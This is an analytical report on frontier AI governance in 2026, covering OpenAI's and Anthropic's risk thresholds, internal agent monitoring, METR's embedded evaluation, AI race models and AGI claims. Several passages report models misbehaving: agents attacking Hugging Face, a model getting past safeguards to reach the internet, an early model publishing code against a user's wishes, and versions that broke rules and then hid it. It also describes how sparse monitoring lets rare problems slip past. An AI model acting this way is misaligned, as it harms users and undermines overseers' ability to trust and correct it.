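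On 7 August, less than three weeks after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra was at the Critical level. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model, as it explains in *Path to Astra*. The version it began releasing two days later refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

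OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the risk. Anthropic did the same for one of its biological thresholds, applying safeguards although it was not confident whether Claude Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training make known weapons. However, it treated a similarly uncertain case in research automation as below the threshold.

That difference is partly reasonable, because a filter can block requests about weapons, but no filter stops a company's own researchers from using the model to work faster. The main safeguard would be to use the model less, which would slow the developer's research.

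OpenAI and Anthropic also restricted their models' cyber abilities for different reasons. OpenAI had a written threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic says its policy didn't require it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public, so that decision rested on its judgement at the time. A written threshold helps outsiders notice if a company fails to act, but it covers only dangers that someone anticipated.

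### What everyday use revealed

Before giving its staff broad access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model was likely to damage the company's systems. The model passed, but Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that its most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when employees used it on long tasks with network access. An early version published some internal code on a public website against the user's wishes. In another case, an employee asked it to stop one job and it stopped others too.

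Rare behaviour is hard to find in a short test. In fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000, a test with 1,000 interactions has about a 1% chance of including a case. A million interactions would almost certainly include several. Anthropic says the severe incidents all involved early versions and that later training greatly reduced the problem, though it may not have eliminated it.

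Everyday use also exposed faults in Anthropic's procedures. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the system card, reports errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The company didn't think these errors created significant danger with this model, but wrote that the same standard of care would be inadequate for a much more capable one. Some oversights, found late in the evaluation, could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

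Developers can find problems through use only if someone looks for them. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. According to Mint, an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their actions. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people saw about 50 of them, or 1 in 2,000. A new kind of problem would reach a person only if the automatic systems ranked it among the most urgent.

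### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators often get an early version of a model and limited time to test it. METR and Epoch AI both tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release. Access to the model isn't enough to measure AI's effect on research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the company.

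METR got much more of that evidence during its 11 weeks at Anthropic. It saw results for unreleased models, as well as data on computing power and staffing, and it interviewed about 15 employees. But it didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

Readers of METR's report see even less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted parts of it. METR had the right to say when Anthropic removed something, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Infobae notes that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Full access wouldn't have settled everything, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the hidden data.

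Anthropic also publishes its own reports with redactions. It lets its technical staff and some outside reviewers read the full text of its risk update, and asks the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a useful check, though Anthropic still controls the text that the public sees. METR also depends on the companies it examines to give it access. Its *Featured Research* page acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided model access and computing credit.

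Timing also limits what outsiders know. The Indian Express reports that three of the models in METR's study finished training between July and October and were still unreleased in November. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model can help with research for months before the public can read about its tests.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators could observe a model's effect on research as it happens instead of reconstructing it afterwards. They would be most useful if they could also publish any disagreement with the company's decision about a threshold, with enough evidence for others to judge it.

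## How competition affects testing and caution

A developer that spends an extra month on testing gives its rivals a month to catch up. A simple mathematical model shows how this pressure could lead even a developer that fears disaster to take large risks. Developers' actions in 2025 and 2026 were more mixed. They weakened some promises because of their competitors, but they also paused training and held back AI models to their own disadvantage.

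### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses how much care to take, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's care affects the outcome. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

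Each team values building a safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader takes care s, the follower has two options:

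- It can let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e).
- It can overtake by taking slightly less care than s − D, which is worth almost s − D.

Overtaking is better if s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader will lose the race if it takes more care than that, and it has no reason to take less. Therefore

leader's care = D/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's care is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, care falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, which also works for more than two teams if D is the gap between the first and second teams.

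The first example shows why the leader can't just be more careful. If it raised its care from 0.4 to 0.5, the follower would gain more by overtaking (almost 0.3) than by letting it win (0.25). The leader always wins in this model, so the follower's threat only makes the AI more dangerous. The threat is worst when the teams are nearly level. For example, a lead of 0.05 with an enmity of 0.5 gives a 90% risk.

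Real companies have reasons to be careful that the model leaves out. A developer whose AI system breaks into another company's computers can lose customers or face lawsuits long before anyone has won the race. Some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so it doesn't always put a developer at a disadvantage. The percentages show whether each factor raises or lowers risk, but they are not estimates of real risk.

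People in a laboratory game behaved somewhat like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. The follower in the model also takes less care than the leader (0.2 compared with 0.4 in the first example). Participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices as well. But they were not running companies, and their choices could not cause a real disaster.

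### What the teams know about one another

The model's most surprising result is that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. The table shows the risk of disaster with two teams, calculated from their formulas.

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
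|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team without this information can't tell whether the race is close, so being slightly less careful is unlikely to change the result. A team that knows it is weak knows it must take risks to win. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks only if the second team is close behind. Making all capabilities public can therefore be safer than letting each team know only its own, as in the last two rows, but it can also be more dangerous, as in the second row.

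Adding more teams usually increases the risk. With an enmity of 1, a µ of 1 and public capabilities, the risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

Later models of races between countries give more weight to the benefits of information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge except in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. The race in the 2013 model is fully decisive because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a country that overestimates its rival spends too much on capability and too little on safety.

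Being behind doesn't always lead to recklessness either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a country would use a technology before learning how to make it safe. They find that a country that is behind holds back until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. Very hostile rivals may not show the same restraint.

AI developers can test a rival's released models, but they can't see what it is training. OpenAI explained in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) why it was publishing its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI wants developers to use it, along with other tests, as the basis for shared safety standards. In the 2013 model, telling close rivals how close they are could make them less careful, so publishing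 the figures is safer if the standards follow soon.

### How rivalry can lead to misjudgement

The teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, but real developers have to estimate it, and competition can make their estimates worse.

Competition can affect caution by shortening tests. In the earlier testing example, a clean result lowered the chance of a dangerous ability from 20% to 7% when the test missed the ability 30% of the time and gave false alarms 5% of the time. If the developer rushes the test and it misses the ability 60% of the time, with the same false alarm rate, the remaining chance is (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95), or 14%. The developer may not notice the difference, since a clean result looks the same either way. If its rule is to add safeguards whenever the chance is above 9%, it should add them after the rushed test, but it won't if it still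 assumes that the test misses the ability only 30% of the time.

Competition also increases the number of companies making the same judgement. Suppose five developers each have a model with a dangerous ability, and each wrongly clears its model 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

If rushed testing doubles each developer's error rate to 20%, the chance that at least one developer is wrong rises to 67%. To keep that chance at 10%, each developer could be wrong only about 2% of the time.

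Their mistakes probably aren't independent, because developers use similar tests. If all five made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10%, but none of them could warn the others when the test failed. If their mistakes were independent, the developer that wrongly cleared its model would also be likely to release it first, because the others would still be adding safeguards. Customers might then move to the careless developer, which would pressure the rest to follow.

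### Weaker promises

The clearest report of shorter testing is *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, published by the *Financial Times* in April 2025. It reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating its tests.

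Both explanations could be right. An automated test that runs overnight may find as much as a week of manual testing. But automation doesn't help much with abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and people often need time with a model to discover them.

In the same month, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and check that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had included a similar clause in its October 2024 policy, arguing that it would add little to a danger a rival had already created.

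That argument is reasonable for a single company. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one model, blocking the same request on another does less good. But if every company has such a clause, the others could treat one company's mistaken release as a reason to lower their own standards. In the earlier example, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five developers wrongly clears its model.

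Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, under the new version of its policy it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The promise is therefore weakest when competitors are close. This is close to what the race model predicts, because care in the model depends on the size of the lead.

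### Pauses and delays

Later in 2026 both companies slowed down some of their work.

| When | Developer | What it did | Stated reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run | The attack on Hugging Face |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An internal model got past safeguards to reach the internet |
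| September | OpenAI | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment, with no incident |

OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and complains that it increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes what triggered that pause, and Axios described the earlier one, in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to 28 September and says OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns. By early December, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which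 thezvi, in *AI #197*, calls the latest frontier model.

Anthropic's six-week delay, unlike OpenAI's pauses, did not follow an incident. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that more than 100 others are following. Smaller-scale research has continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei says the delay will last longer if he isn't satisfied with the company's security by January.

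Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. If the research feedback loop is already speeding up progress, the wait would slow progress slightly at each new generation.

Outsiders have little way of checking either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original November date and the new one. The company also decides what counts as safety research during the 14 days. The post accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because its stock-market prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It adds that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule.

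Amodei argued for a slower pace in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States seek similar agreements with other governments. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers.

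Amodei also thinks that competition can make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asked new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterward. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, whose progress also speeds up everyone else. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that this is a bad trade because Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence in exchange for safety standards that he considers far too low.

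### What competition has actually changed

Competition has changed developers' written commitments, since OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's revised policy both refer to competitors. It has also reduced what the public can learn about AI models, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's study to avoid speeding up other developers.

The effect on testing is less certain. The *Financial Times*' sources blamed competition for the shorter tests in 2025, but OpenAI gave another explanation. Nobody has published a case in which a developer clearly missed a dangerous ability because it was hurrying to beat a rival. OpenAI's staff misjudged their agents' message board in June, but that mistake may have had nothing to do with competition. The calculations about rushed tests and multiple developers show what could go wrong, but their error rates are only examples.

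The pauses are evidence that a developer can slow down even in a close race. With leads of only a few months, the simple race model predicts very little care unless enmity is also low, so other motives must matter too, such as fear of an accident or concern for the company's reputation or its employees' views. But the pauses don't show how long the companies would have waited without rivals. Altman wants to slow down jointly with the other leading developers, and OpenAI asks for shared standards so that caution doesn't become a disadvantage. Both positions suggest that competition still limits how cautious OpenAI is willing to be on its own.

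### Outside audits

An audit can change a developer's incentives if cutting corners is likely to be discovered and discovery is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a team that ignores safety may be found out and then loses its entire benefit. Suppose skipping some tests would increase a developer's expected profit by 25%. With a chance p of discovery, the developer gains only if

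1.25 × (1 − p) > 1

Suppose a developer could raise its profit by 25 percent by skipping safety tests. If it would lose its entire profit when caught, an audit that catches more than one case in five would remove the incentive to skip them. But if it would lose only a tenth of its profit, skipping the tests would pay even if the auditor caught every case, because the developer would still make 1.125 times what it would have made by testing (1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125).

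Anthropic has made discovery more likely. Since October, a team from METR has had access like that of employees, under an arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six people, with office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. They can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, and METR can publicly question the company's redactions. Other evaluators have less access, and some need Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI has announced that it will also allow some form of embedded evaluators, according to thezvi.

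A bad finding still has weak consequences. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to employees of AI companies, and has only the authority that Anthropic allows it. The details of METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which appeared a month later, answered some concerns about publication but not the one about authority. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a training run or a release. Bad publicity may still matter to a company that competes for staff and customers on its reputation for safety, though it would matter less to a developer without that reputation.

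### Incident reporting

Public reports of accidents would help developers learn from one another's mistakes and discourage careless testing, but voluntary reporting is slow. Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. KTVU notes that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

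Incident-reporting rules have a weakness when they apply to testing, because a company can report only the incidents it notices. A developer that monitors its models closely will find and report more problems, so it will look more dangerous than one that hardly checks. Reporting works better alongside embedded evaluators, who can tell whether a company with few incidents is careful or just isn't looking.

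### The White House accord and limits on speed

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan (2026) explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. It says turning the steps into law may make sense later.

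The accord also doesn't cover how fast companies may develop AI. Gan, an economist, models three developers that divide their computing power between research on capabilities, research on safety and serving customers. All three face the danger of a catastrophe, but they compete for a commercial prize. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from an AI Futures Project scenario. The table compares the race with three changes to it.

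| Change from the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One developer almost stops capability research | 57% |
| Every developer raises its safety share from 5% to 25% | 54% |
| A common rule limits every developer to the same very low level of capability research | 6% |

In a model of competing developers, when one developer slows down alone, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%. This reduces risk by about 27% as much as a common rule for all developers would. If better audits make safety research more productive, developers respond by racing faster, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

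These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan set the strength of the contest to make developers race at the assumed speed, so the model isn't independent evidence that they race because of the prize. When the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, competition for the prize explains, on average, less than half of the difference between the race and the common rule. The comparison is more useful than the numbers because it shows why a company might sign an accord about audits and still have as much to gain from going faster.

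Amodei's November proposals for American law, which had not become law by early December, would change that incentive more directly. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that they include mandatory risk assessments, tests by government agencies or licensed auditors that could block a dangerous model, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from building its own successor without human involvement. Regulators could also block training or release beyond certain levels of ability if a developer lacked matching safeguards. A developer that waited would then no longer fall behind its American rivals, because they would have to wait too.

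Developers can't easily arrange a common limit by themselves. Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. A company that secretly continued at full speed while the others slowed down could also gain a large lead, so a limit would require someone to check how each company uses its computing power.

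Another approach is to make losing the race less bad. In the 2013 race model, a leader that is 0.2 ahead takes complete care if enmity falls to 0.2. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses that model to study an agreement in which companies promise in advance to share extremely large profits from AI. A company that expects a share of its rival's profits has less reason to take risks to win. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine a similar bargain between countries, in which the country that is behind gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large.

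That condition could matter for China, which an American law would not bind. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A single 90-day wait would fit within that lead, but repeated waits could use it up unless China slowed down too.

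## Who gains from declaring or denying AGI

Calling a system AGI can attract investors, end a contract or prompt new regulation. Anyone who would gain or lose from this has a reason to use or avoid the label regardless of what the system can do, so the label alone is weak evidence about the system. It is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests. For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made those interests unusually clear.

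### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter gave the public definition of AGI, and according to the news site AI Productivity, OpenAI's board decided whether a system qualified. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI and controlled the decision.

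A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Microsoft was one of those investors, so OpenAI could no longer use a declaration to cut it off until OpenAI's systems were at least able to generate Microsoft's full return. This was a poor test of intelligence because a narrow product could pass if enough people bought it. The two companies could also argue for years about whether a system was able to earn money it had not yet earned.

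In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI still stood to gain from a declaration, because verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights to its technology. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, if that access hadn't already expired in 2030. Microsoft had less to lose than before, because it had secured rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026).

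The panel never had to decide anything. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms, which are still in force. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but OpenAI can now license its technology to others. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The share is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Exame reports that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI.

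The companies had commercial reasons to renegotiate. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the deal, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider, while Microsoft profits mainly as a shareholder.

Microsoft's interest in the label may therefore have reversed. Until April, it would have lost valuable rights if the panel had verified AGI. Now it would lose nothing, and its stake in OpenAI (about 27% before the new deal, according to Exame) would gain value if a declaration impressed investors. If Microsoft had said in March 2026 that OpenAI had built AGI, the statement would have been strong evidence, and much stronger than the same statement today, because it would have gone against Microsoft's interests under its contract.

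### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four months after the clause ended. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

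Brockman was also vague about which model had reached AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said it might be Astra, the model before it or the one after. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes his clearest statement: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

News outlets reported these remarks differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Brockman told journalists Astra qualifies as AGI. An opinion article, Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, says that OpenAI never made that claim. The two accounts are compatible because Brockman gave a personal opinion and the company made no formal declaration. This gave OpenAI the headlines without committing it to a claim that anyone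 could check.

The Free Press Journal reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", credited Nvidia's hardware, and said that another 400,000 of its chips would soon come online. Nvidia sells more chips if developers believe that chips lead to AGI, so his post also promoted the company's products.

The AGI Society, a research association, replied on 10 September that neither man had defined AGI or given a test for it, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It also objected to crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the claims, OpenAI had announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check the proof.

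ARC Prize, on whose games Astra earned its most famous scores, praised the model but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Other researchers distrusted some of OpenAI's figures. OpenAI changed several of them after the launch, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It changed Astra's published hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) from 4.2% to 2.0%, then restored the original number.

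Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University blamed the practice of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the best score. Suppose a model averages 60% on a test, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The best of ten runs will average about 63%, although the model is no better. A company that publishes only its best run will therefore overstate the model's ability, even if it conducted every run honestly.

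Astra led its competitors on many of the tests that OpenAI reported, but it did less well in independent testing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its general index, the same as OpenAI's previous model and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, Live Science reports. The firm also found that Astra did worse than its predecessor at customer support and scientific programming.

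### Two definitions applied to Astra

To meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, Astra would have to work largely on its own and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. The results closest to that standard come from tests of practical computer work. These scores are OpenAI's own, as reported by the AGI Society and Live Science.

| Test | Kind of work | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
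| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | System administration and software engineering | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Business processes that involve several programs | 41.4% |

The published evidence doesn't establish that Astra meets the charter's definition, even for desk work alone. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, but the scores don't show how many of the tasks a skilled person would complete in the same conditions. Astra's result would support the claim if professionals averaged 35%, but would count heavily against it if they averaged 90%. An office worker who completed only 41% of routine business processes would soon lose the job, but the benchmark's tasks may be harder than routine ones.

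Whether a model counts as AGI also depends on the wording of the definition. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, paraphrases OpenAI's earlier definition as the ability to do "all" economically valuable work as well as or better than humans, but the charter uses "most". Astra clearly fails the "all" version because it can't do physical jobs.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. There is a good case that Astra meets the efficiency part of that definition within ARC Prize's games. With OpenAI's own memory features switched on, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure and acknowledges that they didn't.

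The games provide much less evidence about "any skill", because they have fixed rules and definite goals, which a skill like managing a difficult colleague lacks. The number of moves is also only one measure of efficiency. A person can learn one of these games without first reading a large part of the internet, so Astra would look far less efficient if the comparison included everything each had already learned from. By ARC Prize's definition, Astra has passed part of the test in one small area.

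### Reasons to claim AGI and reasons to deny it

A developer's strongest reason to claim AGI is money. Exame reports that the new Microsoft deal also helps OpenAI prepare for a stock-market listing, and investors would probably pay more for shares in a company that seemed to have reached AGI first. The claim may also attract talented researchers and customers. At an Amazon event on 1 December, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Amazon now sells OpenAI's models, so it benefits from such claims too.

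A developer's reasons to deny having built AGI mostly concern obligations. If it says that its system outperforms professionals without supervision, a customer harmed by the system can quote that statement in court. Calling the system AGI could also lead politicians to demand stricter rules. But The Next Web reports that the European Commission can already evaluate a model once it is on the market, whatever its developer calls it.

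Promised safeguards create a subtler incentive, which is to underrate a model's capability. The day before Altman's speech, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on safeguards before each step up in capability. Under such an agreement, a developer could avoid having to stop and add safeguards by rating its model just below the next step instead of just above it.

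OpenAI's 2018 charter gives it a reason to deny that a competitor has AGI. In the charter, the company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to admit that the other project was ahead.

One company can face these pressures at the same time. Its chief executive can tell investors that the age of AGI has begun while its safety staff report that a particular dangerous ability is still missing. The company can maintain both statements because they are meant for different audiences and use different words.

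### When a company's statements conflict

A developer could advertise a model as AGI while reporting in its system card that the model is below the threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross Anthropic's version of that threshold if, for example, it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost.

Both statements can be true if the advertisement uses the charter's definition. AI research is a tiny share of economically valuable work, so a system could outperform people at most of that work and still be a poor researcher. An example is Clerk, the imagined office system that makes poor choices about what to investigate.

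If the advertisement means that the model can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people, the developer's two statements contradict each other. AI research is a cognitive task, so a model that met this definition could replace the company's researchers and would be above the threshold. But a system could also cross the threshold without being AGI, if it did only AI research.

OpenAI's public statements come close to this case. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026, but OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These statements are consistent if AGI only has to be able to do "most" work. They are harder to reconcile under the definition The Next Web attributes to OpenAI, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", although "generally" leaves some room for exceptions.

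Two statements can also conflict because they rest on different evidence, even if their definitions are compatible. A company might advertise a score achieved with its best harness, then test for dangerous abilities with a weaker one. Customers and safety staff would in effect be judging different systems, and the safety report would describe the weaker one. Astra's scores on the ARC Prize games differed by 37 points depending on the harness.

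The standard of proof also matters. OpenAI added safeguards to Astra once it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. A company that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a dangerous ability should add them before it is confident enough to advertise that ability. If it advertises a model as able to do any professional's job while reporting that it has ruled out automated research, it is demanding more proof for the conclusion that would require it to add safeguards.

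### Moving the bar

Critics can make the opposite error by demanding something new each time AI passes a test, so that no result could prove them wrong. Musser recalls that researchers changed their view of what separates people from machines after programs won at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared. Each change may have been reasonable on its own.

ARC-AGI-3 looks like a recent example. Before Astra, when the best models scored below 1%, Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* presented the games as a way to prove that AI was not yet as smart as people. After Astra succeeded, ARC Prize said the result didn't prove AGI and began considering harder tests.

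ARC Prize was consistent, though. When it launched the games, it said that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games test for something AGI requires, but a system that passes could lack other requirements. Still, ARC Prize exists to measure the gap between AI and AGI, so it has an interest in finding that a gap remains.

Some critics set a standard above human level. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster. Under a definition based on human ability, matching a leading researcher would be a success. His other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark, is fairer because many people have one. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says a truly intelligent system would learn much better than people while having read far less.

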